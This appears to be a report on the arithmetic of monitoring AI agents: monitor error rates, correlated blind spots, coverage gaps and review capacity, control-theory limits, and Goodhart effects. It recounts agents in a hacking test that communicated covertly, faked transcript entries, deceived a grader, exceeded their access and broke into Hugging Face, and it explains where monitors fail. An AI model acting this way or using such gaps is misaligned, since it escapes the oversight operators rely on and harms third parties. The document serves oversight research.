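Even an operator that knew its monitor's miss and false alarm rates would have to work out how many errors to expect across a very large number of tasks, and how much harm those errors could do.

### A million runs a day

In a hypothetical example, an operator's agents complete a million runs a day, where a run is one agent's work on one task. One run in 100,000 involves serious misconduct. A monitor inspects every run, with a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%. These rates are roughly what the deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B achieved on staged examples.

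| Result | Number per day |
|---|---|
| Runs with misconduct | 10 |
| Bad runs flagged | 9.5 |
| Bad runs missed | 0.5, or one every two days |
| Innocent runs flagged | About 10,000 |

The monitor misses about 180 bad runs a year, but false alarms are the more immediate problem. Only about one flag in 1,050 is for real misconduct. If checking a flag takes five minutes, checking them all would take more than 100 people working eight hours a day. If the staff can check only 100 randomly chosen flags a day, they will find about one bad run every ten days. Ten occur every day, so the whole process catches only about 1% of them, even though the monitor flags 95%.

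This operator would gain more from fewer false alarms than from catching the last 5% of misconduct. For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, the same as the rate of misconduct. The operator could also use a second monitor to re-examine every flag. If it has the same error rates as the first monitor and its errors are independent, it would reduce the false alarms from 10,000 to 100 a day and still flag 9 of the 10 bad runs, leaving 109 flags a day, which people could read.

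### Harm from one act and harm from several steps

Suppose agents commit n bad acts and the monitor misses each with probability m, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of them is (1 − m) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of at least one miss = 1 − (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>.

| Miss rate | 10 bad acts | 100 bad acts | 1,000 bad acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |
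| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

In the example, agents commit ten bad acts a day, or 1,000 in 100 days. To keep the chance of missing any of them to 5%, the operator needs a miss rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. That is almost a thousand times lower than the monitor's 5% miss rate. It would also be hard to confirm, because to be 95% confident of it, the operator would have to stage nearly 60,000 bad acts and see the monitor catch every one.

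This calculation applies when a single act does the damage, such as deleting a database with no backup. A monitor that is good by current standards will eventually miss such an act if agents attempt it often enough. The operator therefore has to make the act impossible or make attempts much rarer.

Many harmful plans take several steps, and the operator may need to notice only one step to stop the plan. If so, a plan with k steps succeeds with probability m<sup>k</sup>, where m is the miss rate. At a miss rate of 5%, a three-step plan succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts. The next table shows the highest miss rate that would keep the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts to 5%.

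| Steps that must all go unnoticed | Highest tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 37% |

The tolerable miss rate therefore varies by a factor of several thousand with the kind of harm. A monitor that misses a third of suspicious steps could be good enough to stop a long plan but not a single destructive command. The higher tolerable rates apply only if someone acts on a flag before the plan's last step, and if missing one step does not make the monitor more likely to miss the next.

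### Misses that happen together

Misses are rarely independent, because whatever causes a monitor to miss one step of a plan often causes it to miss the others. Suppose a monitor misses every step of one type of plan, which makes up 4% of all attempts, and about 1% of the steps in all other plans. Its overall miss rate is still about 5%, but a three-step plan now gets through 4% of the time, which is 320 times the 0.0125% expected if misses were independent. Adding more steps hardly lowers this rate, since the monitor will miss those steps too in the plans it can't recognise.

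The same arithmetic applies to three monitors that inspect the same act. If their misses are independent, all three fail once in 8,000 cases. If they share the 4% blind spot, all three fail in 4% of cases, and the second and third monitors add almost nothing.

When a single act is enough to do the damage, a shared cause does not change the average number of misses, but it makes them cluster. An operator might see no sign of trouble for months and then miss every bad act once agents begin to use a method that the monitor cannot recognise. Copies of one model are likely to arrive at similar methods, and agents that communicate can pass methods to each other.

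METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of the July intrusion into Hugging Face, describes two AI reviewers failing on the same record. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. In this one, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The second checked the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. METR had no specific evidence that either reviewer meant to mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the intrusion, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

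A second opinion is worth more when it comes from a different model or a different kind of evidence, such as a probe.

### Activity that no monitor inspects

Gaps in coverage are an extreme case of misses that happen together, because all the monitors miss any misconduct in activity that none of them inspects. If monitors inspect a share c of all activity and miss a share m of the misconduct in it, the miss rate for the whole system is 1 − c(1 − m). With 95% coverage and a 5% miss rate, the system misses nearly 10% of misconduct. At that coverage, even perfect monitors would leave the system's miss rate at 5%. The rate will be higher than the formula gives if misconduct is more common in the unmonitored part, for example because agents there have fewer restrictions.

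In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on the monitoring of its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitoring system had inspected tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level. At this rate, the million runs a day in the example would produce between 10 and 100 alerts a day, few enough for people to read.

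These figures do not give a miss rate, though OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. That is some evidence that the monitor catches what people notice. But employees tend to notice conspicuous misconduct, which a monitor is also likely to catch, so the comparison is weak evidence about misconduct that both would miss.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers qualify their claims of nearly complete monitoring coverage. Anthropic's assessment covers only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI reports monitoring in "most" deployment settings. Agents can also create gaps. OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring disabled, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring.

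### How little people read

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research from a company's staff to its agents, including doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

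Anthropic does not publish the total number of records, but Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the share that the monitors flag. That share is 0.1% to 0.2%, so 100,000 flags a week imply a total of 50 to 100 million records. By this estimate, people read between one in a million and one in two million records. The March figures for OpenAI imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding runs reached human reviewers.

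Human review of a small share of records can be enough if misconduct is rare and the monitors rank cases well, because the 50 records that people read could then include most of the serious cases. At Anthropic, automated filters and AI-written summaries narrow down the 100,000 flags before human review. But each stage can lose real cases. If a monitor catches 95% of misconduct, the filters keep 90% of that, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they see, the whole process catches 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

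Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies test monitors and human reviewers together by planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, and counting how many get past both. American airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays that bag screeners check. These tests probably make detection look better than it is, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. They are also too small to confirm a very low miss rate. At 50 human reviews a week, working through 60,000 planted flaws would take about 23 years.

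Review capacity matters most during an incident. If 60 cases a week need human review and people can handle 50, the backlog after a year is 520 cases, and a new case waits more than ten weeks. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once, which would take almost two years to clear at 50 a week. But a company could review cases faster in an emergency, and it would not need to read all 5,000 flags before stopping the agents responsible. The backlog is more dangerous if the one flag that would have led somebody to stop them is sitting unread in it.

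### Delay after a correct flag

A monitor that catches everything is still inadequate if the response takes too long. In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet. A person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes, but as Pistillo and colleagues note, OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Nearly 90% of the delay came after the review had begun, so even an instant alert would have saved little time. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take about 1,000 actions during the whole delay.

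People take longer to review less urgent flags. Anthropic says people almost always review a record within a week of its creation, or within a few days when a model is newly deployed. That is fast enough to find patterns of misconduct or decide whether to retrain a model, but too slow to interrupt an agent. Some monitors block individual actions immediately, but an agent can keep looking for a way around the block until somebody stops the run.

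### What OpenAI noticed before and during the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how these kinds of failure combine. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they began leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software. The table is based on OpenAI's August 2026 technical report.

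| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to exchange messages |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it | Staff rebuilt the server and blocked the known routes, and testing resumed on 7 July |
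| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert | Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI didn't connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

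METR received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, so a lack of records was not the main problem. METR estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI describes the agents as highly explicit in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the automated grader.

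About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, in which agents had made the transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning.

OpenAI failed to notice the intrusion as it happened because it had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding and not on research tests like this one. The transcripts existed, but no monitor was checking them for this kind of misconduct. This gap was a common cause of the misses across about 700 agents. Independent misses could not plausibly explain the failure, since even a monitor with a 99% chance of missing each agent would have had only about a one in 1,100 chance of missing all 700.

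The agents didn't misbehave independently of one another either. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began soon joined it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 700 that took part were between roughly 1% and 7% of the total. An average rate such as one bad run in 100,000 can therefore be a poor guide to how many bad runs happen in the worst week. If there had been one flag for each of the 700 agents, people reading 50 a week would have needed 14 weeks to read them all. However, a single flag would have been enough if it had led someone to stop the test.

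The earlier warnings failed for different reasons. On 27 June the observation was correct and came two weeks before the intrusion; the failure was the decision to let the test continue. On 5 July staff intervened but closed only the routes they knew about. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Because their picture of the system was wrong, they fixed a compromised server but not the behaviour that had compromised it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

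The alert of 19 July came too late, six days after the intrusion had ended. The response was fast enough for this incident, at five and a half hours to stop the test. The agents had regained internet access about three days before they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face, so staff could have prevented the theft with the same response time if the alert had come on 8, 9 or 10 July.

When OpenAI replayed the intrusion through its newer monitoring, the alert came more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, its auto-review tool, in which one model checks another's riskier commands, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. That fits the arithmetic for plans with many steps, which give even a mediocre monitor enough chances to catch something. Both results come from OpenAI, and METR's investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's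 safeguards are. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June. When a severe alert comes in, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Even after the event, people could read only a small part of the record. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits on AI agents, which produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. They checked what they could and found several errors, including one where an agent preparing a chart had overlooked a large amount of the data. The investigators expect that other errors remain, but say they could not have completed a similar investigation in that time without AI help.

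## How faster drift raises the amount of observation needed

In the earlier examples, misconduct occurred at a fixed rate, such as one run in 100,000. Drift can be worse, because a deviation that nobody corrects may grow and become harder to correct. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep a machine or process on target, has exact results on how much observation such a system needs. These results show how the tolerable monitoring error depends on the speed of drift, but engineers proved them for simple equations, so they don't predict what any AI system will do.

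### A deviation that grows by itself

The simplest model describes a system by a single number x, its deviation from what the operator wants. At each step,

new x = a × x + correction + disturbance.

A disturbance is any outside push, such as an unusual task. The growth factor a determines how deviations change between corrections. If a is below 1, deviations shrink by themselves and the operator hardly needs to observe them. At a = 0.9, for example, if x starts at 0, disturbances of at most 0.05 can never push it beyond 0.5. If a is above 1, the system is unstable, and an uncorrected deviation keeps growing. It doubles about every seven steps at a = 1.1 and every step at a = 2.

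An AI system's deviation might grow in this way if agents copied one another's shortcuts, as they could on the message board before the Hugging Face intrusion. Stein (2003) writes in *Respect the unstable* that inadequate control of unstable systems has led to deaths, and that most of the dangerous uses of automatic control involve unstable systems that diverge too fast for a person to control by hand.

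### One correct answer per doubling

According to the data-rate theorem, an operator can keep x bounded only by receiving more than log<sub>2</sub>(a) bits of information about it per step. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The threshold is 0.14 bits per step at a = 1.1 and 1 bit at a = 2. An uncorrected deviation doubles log<sub>2</sub>(a) times per step, so the operator always needs slightly more than one correct yes-or-no answer per doubling. Tatikonda and Mitter published a version of the theorem in 2004, and Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, extended it to systems with random disturbances.

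The reasoning behind the theorem concerns how precisely the operator knows x:

1. Suppose the operator knows only that x lies somewhere in a range of width 8.
2. During the next step, growth stretches this range to 8a.
3. A message of R bits can tell the operator which of 2<sup>R</sup> equal parts contains x, which reduces the width to 8a/2<sup>R</sup>.
4. A correction can move the remaining range back to the centre but cannot make it narrower.

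The range therefore shrinks only if 2<sup>R</sup> is greater than a. With a = 2 and one bit per step, a range of width 8 stretches to 16, and the message halves it back to 8. Any disturbance adds a little width at every step, so exactly one bit is not enough.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) showed in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that a monitor sending one message at each step needs ⌊a⌋ + 1 different messages, where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down to a whole number. If a is at least 1 but below 2, two messages are enough, such as "too high" and "too low". At a = 2, the monitor needs three.

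Control becomes much looser near the threshold. If disturbances never exceed w, a monitor that sends one bit per step can guarantee, at best, that the deviation stays within w/(1 − a/2). For w = 0.05, that limit is 0.11 at a = 1.1, 0.5 at a = 1.8 and 1.0 at a = 1.9.

A rare, very large disturbance can push x outside the range that the operator is dividing up, so the answers "too high" and "too low" no longer locate it. In the scheme that Kostina and colleagues propose, the monitor occasionally uses its message to report whether x is still inside the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches ever larger ranges until it finds x. Operators of AI systems have a similar reason to use some of their monitoring to check for behaviour that their usual monitors weren't designed to recognise.

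Only correct information counts toward the theorem's requirement, and a monitor that makes mistakes provides less of it. Suppose a monitor answers a yes-or-no question at each step and its errors are random. If it is wrong 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, which is more than enough at a = 1.1 but too little at a = 2. If it is wrong 30% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.12 bits, and no method of correction can keep x bounded even at a = 1.1.

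A monitor above the threshold can still allow occasional very large deviations. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that if messages can always contain errors, the chance of a large deviation falls no faster than a power law as its size grows. For instance, deviations above 100 might be a hundredth as common as deviations above 10. If deviations followed a bell curve with a typical size of 10, the operator would practically never see one above 100.

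### Observations that arrive only some of the time

An operator may get good observations at irregular times rather than a little information continuously, for instance because staff read a random selection of records. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues studied this case in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), with wireless sensor networks in mind. A Kalman filter is a standard method for estimating the state of a system by combining a prediction with noisy measurements. In their version, each measurement arrives with probability p and is otherwise lost.

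For the model with a single number, the expected squared error of the estimate stays bounded only if

p > 1 − 1/a<sup>2</sup>.

At a = 1.1, more than 17% of the observations have to arrive. At a = 2, more than 75% do.

The threshold depends on runs of missing observations. Each missing observation multiplies the squared error by about a<sup>2</sup>, which is 4 at a = 2, so a run of k multiplies it by about 4<sup>k</sup>. If 70% of observations arrive, the chance of missing k in a row is 0.3<sup>k</sup>. The product of the two is 1.2<sup>k</sup>, so longer runs contribute more to the average squared error even though they are rarer. If 80% arrive, the product is 0.8<sup>k</sup>, and long runs contribute little.

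Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a growth factor of 1.25, for which the threshold is 36%. The estimation error grew dramatically when 30% of observations arrived, but not when 40% did. An operator who gradually cut the number of observations might therefore see little change until a small further cut made the estimates useless.

The threshold depends partly on what the operator wants to keep small. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the expected error and the expected squared error have different thresholds. By the same reasoning as before, the expected error stays bounded if p exceeds 1 − 1/a, which is 9% at a = 1.1 and 50% at a = 2. If 60% of observations arrive at a = 2, the operator's average error would look acceptable, but rare, enormous errors would make the average squared error grow without limit. The higher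 threshold, for squared error, is the relevant one for an operator worried about disasters.

Sinopoli and colleagues also treat significantly delayed data as lost, because data has to arrive in time to be useful for control. If a deviation doubles every day, a record that staff read after a week may count as no observation.

### When corrections are limited

If the operator can make corrections of any size, inaccurate measurements make the deviation larger but don't make it grow without limit. Suppose each measurement is wrong by at most E and the operator always makes the correction that would cancel the measured deviation. The true deviation x is then at most a × E + w after each step. Doubling E doubles a × E and leaves w unchanged.

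Real corrections have limits. A company can retrain a model only so fast, and it can't recall a document that has left its network. Let U be the largest correction available in one step. In the worst case, a deviation of x becomes a × x − U + w, which is smaller than x only if

x < (U − w)/(a − 1).

The operator can be certain of bringing the system back only while the deviation is below this recovery limit, because a larger deviation can grow faster than any possible correction can reduce it, even if the operator now observes it perfectly.

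As a hypothetical example, let U be 1 and w be 0.05. The recovery limit is 9.5 at a = 1.1 and 0.95 at a = 2. At a = 2, with full corrections and every disturbance pushing outwards, a deviation of 0.90 falls to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.55 over the next three steps, while one of 1.00 rises to 1.05, 1.15 and 1.35. A deviation above 1.05 would keep growing even if every disturbance pushed inwards.

A measurement error can now be fatal, because it can lead the operator to push a healthy system past the limit. Suppose a = 2, x is 0 and the monitor reports 0.5. The operator applies a correction of −1 to cancel the deviation expected at the next step, a disturbance adds −0.05, and x becomes −1.05, which is past the limit. A rule that uses only the latest reading can prevent this only if measurement errors stay below 0.45. At a = 1.1, the same rule tolerates errors of up to about 8.6.

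| Requirement | a = 1.1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for an uncorrected deviation to double | 7.3 | 1 |
| Information needed per step | More than 0.14 bits | More than 1 bit |
| Share of random observations that must arrive | More than 17% | More than 75% |
| Recovery limit | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Largest tolerable measurement error | 8.6 | 0.45 |
| Longest safe gap without any correction, starting from x = 0 | 31 steps | 4 steps |

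The last three rows use the values of U and w from the example. The slower system tolerates about 19 times as much measurement error as the faster one and a gap almost eight times as long.

The limit also affects how forcefully an operator should correct. Gentle corrections, which engineers often recommend to avoid reaching the maximum, suit stable systems better than unstable ones, as Braslavsky and Middleton explain in *On the stabilization of linear unstable systems with control*. They propose an ordinary controller for small deviations and a more forceful one for large deviations, which brings the system back from as far away as is physically possible. The operator of an AI agent could similarly adjust its instructions after a minor problem and halt it after a serious one.

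Being able to halt a system reliably is like having a very large U and makes monitoring errors more tolerable. This advantage shrinks if the operator's business can't function without the system, or if the harm continues after the system stops.

### Having enough different corrections

The size of a correction is only one kind of capacity. In 1956, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated a more general principle, the law of requisite variety, which Chin and colleagues apply to AI. Under this law, a controller needs enough capacity to counteract the range of disturbances it faces. If agents can go wrong in 12 ways that each need a different response, and staff have only four responses, at least eight problems will go uncorrected, however well staff observe them. Staff who have all 12 responses will still have to guess which one to use if the monitor reports only that something is wrong.

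Chin and colleagues interpret capacity broadly, to include how often, how quickly and where the operator can intervene, and whether decision-makers are willing to use all their options. An operator that refuses to consider shutdown has less variety than its equipment allows. Many small disturbances at once can also overwhelm a controller that could have handled each one separately.

According to Chin and colleagues, AI can upset the balance from both sides. It can lower the variety of the human side, because people may lose skills after relying on AI for a long time and organisations may dismiss staff, wrongly assuming that AI can replace them. AI can also overload institutions with material, such as fake evidence in courts and fake submissions to research journals.

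### When the system is more capable than its overseer

The equations treat the quality of observation as fixed, but a weaker overseer may learn less from the same records as the system it oversees becomes more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between language models. One model, the "Guard", has to prevent misconduct, and another, the "Houdini", tries to get past it. The researchers used four games:

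- In Mafia, five villagers act as Guards and try to identify one hidden killer through discussion and votes.
- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the Guard judges who is right without seeing the source text.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini adds a hidden flaw to a working program. The program still has to pass its original tests, and the Guard has to notice the flaw.
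- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI system that tries to escape from a fictional company over five simulated months. The Guard tries to stop it, while a third model decides what happens.

The results use Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

chance that the Guard wins = 1/(1 + 10<sup>(Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400</sup>).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent in a particular game would win about 9% of the time. Each model also has a general capability rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how a model's skill as Guard and as Houdini in each game rises with its general capability.

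They then used these lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a 300-point advantage when both sides are equally capable, but the system is 600 points more capable. In a single stage, the overseer would succeed about 15% of the time. If the gap were split into three stages of 200 points, each stage would succeed 64% of the time, and all three would succeed about 26% of the time. Adding more stages would lower the overall success rate again.

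The table shows the estimated success of oversight at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | Success of oversight | Effect of greater general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters stay about the same |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, villagers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
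| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseers improve, escaping systems stay about the same |

Debate looks best at 51.7%, but that is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time. As the gap widens, the estimates generally fall further, while Debate's settles at about 50%. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year.

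If each new generation of systems requires another round of oversight, and one failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control shrinks with every round. Engels and colleagues call the time until that chance falls to 50% the control half-life. With a 10% failure rate and a new round every six months, the half-life would be about 3.3 years. Cutting the failure rate to 1% would extend it to about 34 years, as would keeping the 10% rate and holding rounds about one-tenth as often. At the success rates in the table, the half-life would be about one round for Debate and less than one for the other games.

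These percentages are extrapolations from fitted lines, and the actual results were milder in at least one game. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers did not do much better than 50% against the weakest Guards. More capable attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but their flaws were no harder to notice. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries instead of training them to be adversarial, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

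Factors other than the gap also matter. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, missed some of its own predecessor's violations. But the different slopes suggest that operators can choose tasks that favour the overseer. Engels and colleagues recommend arrangements in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra capability than the system does.

### What nobody has measured about AI

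Nobody has measured the growth factor a for an AI system. To measure it, an operator would have to watch a deviation grow without correcting it. In practice, developers correct a model and change their monitors at the same time, so the drop in severe flags from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in the replayed Codex tasks, for example, isn't a growth factor. Growth might also be slow for months and then speed up suddenly, in which case an estimate from the slow period would be dangerously low.

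*Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) studies how much information a controller needs when it doesn't know a system's parameters exactly. The controller must at least allow for the fastest possible growth. An operator who knows only that a lies between 1.1 and 2 needs more than 1 bit per step, about seven times the requirement when a is known to be 1.1.

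An AI system can also deviate in many ways at once. It might become less honest, more careless with data and more willing to bypass restrictions, each at a different speed. According to the second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, each unstable direction adds to the information the operator needs. If 100 independent directions each have a growth factor of 1.1, the operator needs nearly 14 bits per step, compared with 0.14 for a single direction. Information about one direction doesn't make up for missing information about another, so excellent monitoring of the system's honesty won't stop its carelessness from growing.

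The simple threshold for random observations also changes in systems with several dimensions, where Sinopoli and colleagues could in general prove only upper and lower bounds on it. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) describes two-dimensional systems in which exceeding 1 − 1/a<sup>2</sup> isn't enough, because whether a second observation adds anything to the first depends on its timing. An AI operator doesn't even have a complete list of the directions in which its system could drift.

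Finally, the formula for random observations assumes that missing observations have nothing to do with the deviation, but an AI system may respond to being observed. An operator that observes 80% of an agent's activity would be above the 75% threshold for a = 2. But if the agent deviates only in the other 20%, the operator never directly observes the deviation, and raising coverage to 90% won't help if the agent can still tell which part is unobserved.

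## What happens when a model is trained on an imperfect monitor's verdicts

If developers train a model to pass a monitor's checks, they can accidentally produce one that misbehaves only where the monitor doesn't detect it, even if the model never plans to. This can happen because undetected misconduct passes the checks as easily as good conduct does.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive, and a monitor flags 90 of the deceptive answers and none of the honest ones. The developers discard the flagged answers and train the model to imitate the rest. Only 10 of the remaining 910 answers are deceptive, so deception falls from 10% to about 1%. But the monitor's miss rate rises from 10% to 100%, because the model now produces only the kinds of deception that the monitor can't recognise.

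Whether the remaining deception spreads depends on what else training rewards. If people also rate the answers and prefer the undetected lies, perhaps because the lies contain better news, each round of training might double the ratio of lies to honest answers. At that rate, 59% of the answers would be deceptive after seven rounds, and the monitor would flag none of them.

### Choosing by a score that contains errors

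This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. How much reliability it loses depends on its errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a simple model in which

score = true value + error.

The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true value that the operator really cares about. If value and error are independent and both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on zero, the expected true value of an answer with score t is

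t × var(value)/(var(value) + var(error)),

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies. If both variances are 1, half of the score reflects true value on average, so choosing an answer that scores 4 over one that scores 2 raises the expected true value from 1 to 2. If the error has a variance of 4, the same choice raises it only from 0.4 to 0.8. A less accurate monitor makes selection less efficient, but the highest score is still the best choice.

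That changes if the error has a heavy tail, which means that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The table compares two hypothetical monitors. In both cases, the true value follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and so does the first monitor's error. The second monitor's error is always at least 1, and it exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x<sup>3</sup>.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
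|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

The second monitor's error has a variance of only 0.75, so a developer who compared variances would prefer it. The two monitors perform similarly up to a score of about 3. But the second monitor's error exceeds 10 once in 1,000 answers, while a true value would exceed 10 only about once in 10<sup>23</sup>. Nearly every answer that it scores far above 10 therefore has that score because of an error, and its true value is close to that of an answer picked at random.

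Kwa and colleagues prove that extreme selection gives no gain over choosing at random if the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy enough tail, and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter. They also prove that the expected true value keeps rising as selection becomes stricter if the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit.

### How selective an operator can be

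El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. When the true value lies in a fixed range and the error follows a power law (a common kind of heavy tail), stricter selection first raises the true value of the selected candidates and then lowers it. They suggest that an operator in this case should keep at least a fraction of roughly √(1/r<sup>2</sup> − 1) of the candidates, where r is the correlation between score and true value. For normal errors, their limit allows much stricter selection.

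| Correlation of score and true value | Smallest fraction to keep, power-law error | Smallest fraction to keep, normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About half | 12% |
| 0.99 | 14% | About 1 in 50 billion |
| 0.99995 | 1% | Practically no limit |

Stricter selection can make the outcome worse beyond the limit for power-law errors, whereas exceeding the limit for normal errors only makes the score less informative. If a developer keeps the best of 16 attempts at a task, or about 6%, the power-law rule requires a correlation of about 0.998, which few monitors of AI conduct are likely to reach.

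In a small simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang generated 100,000 versions of a program that recommends content and scored each by its users' estimated satisfaction. The estimate understated how quickly users become addicted to the content, but its correlation with true satisfaction was still 0.8. The version with the highest score had a true satisfaction of only 986, less than 2% of the best version's 56,539.

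Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of the true value. That assumption is doubtful for monitors of misconduct, which make their largest errors when serious misconduct looks like good conduct. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error depends on the true value but averages zero at every level of it, and the expected true value still falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory that doesn't assume independence.

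### Keeping the trained model close to the original

Developers commonly limit the damage by penalising a model for moving too far from its original version, because they expect the score to be most reliable for the kinds of answers that version gives. They measure the distance as KL divergence, which is zero if the two versions assign identical probabilities to words and grows as the probabilities differ more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of this distance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). According to Kwa and colleagues' summary, true performance begins to fall once training moves the model too far.

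With heavy-tailed errors, however, a model can reach a very high average score while staying close to the original model. Suppose errors follow the 1/x<sup>3</sup> rule again, and training leaves the model unchanged except that one answer in 10,000 now has an erroneous score of a million. The average score rises by 100 and the KL divergence from the original is only about 0.003, but the model is no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed errors, such models can exist for any average score, however high, and any limit on KL divergence above zero, however small.

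It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate an answer. The scores mostly appeared to have light tails, and the texts they found by searching for high scores gained very little. They warn that errors and true value are probably not independent in real systems, and that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

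A developer can also prevent this failure by capping the score. A monitor that outputs only "flagged" or "not flagged" has a built-in cap, so it can't give an enormous score by mistake. However, it can still give the maximum score to misconduct it misses.

### Training with a lie detector

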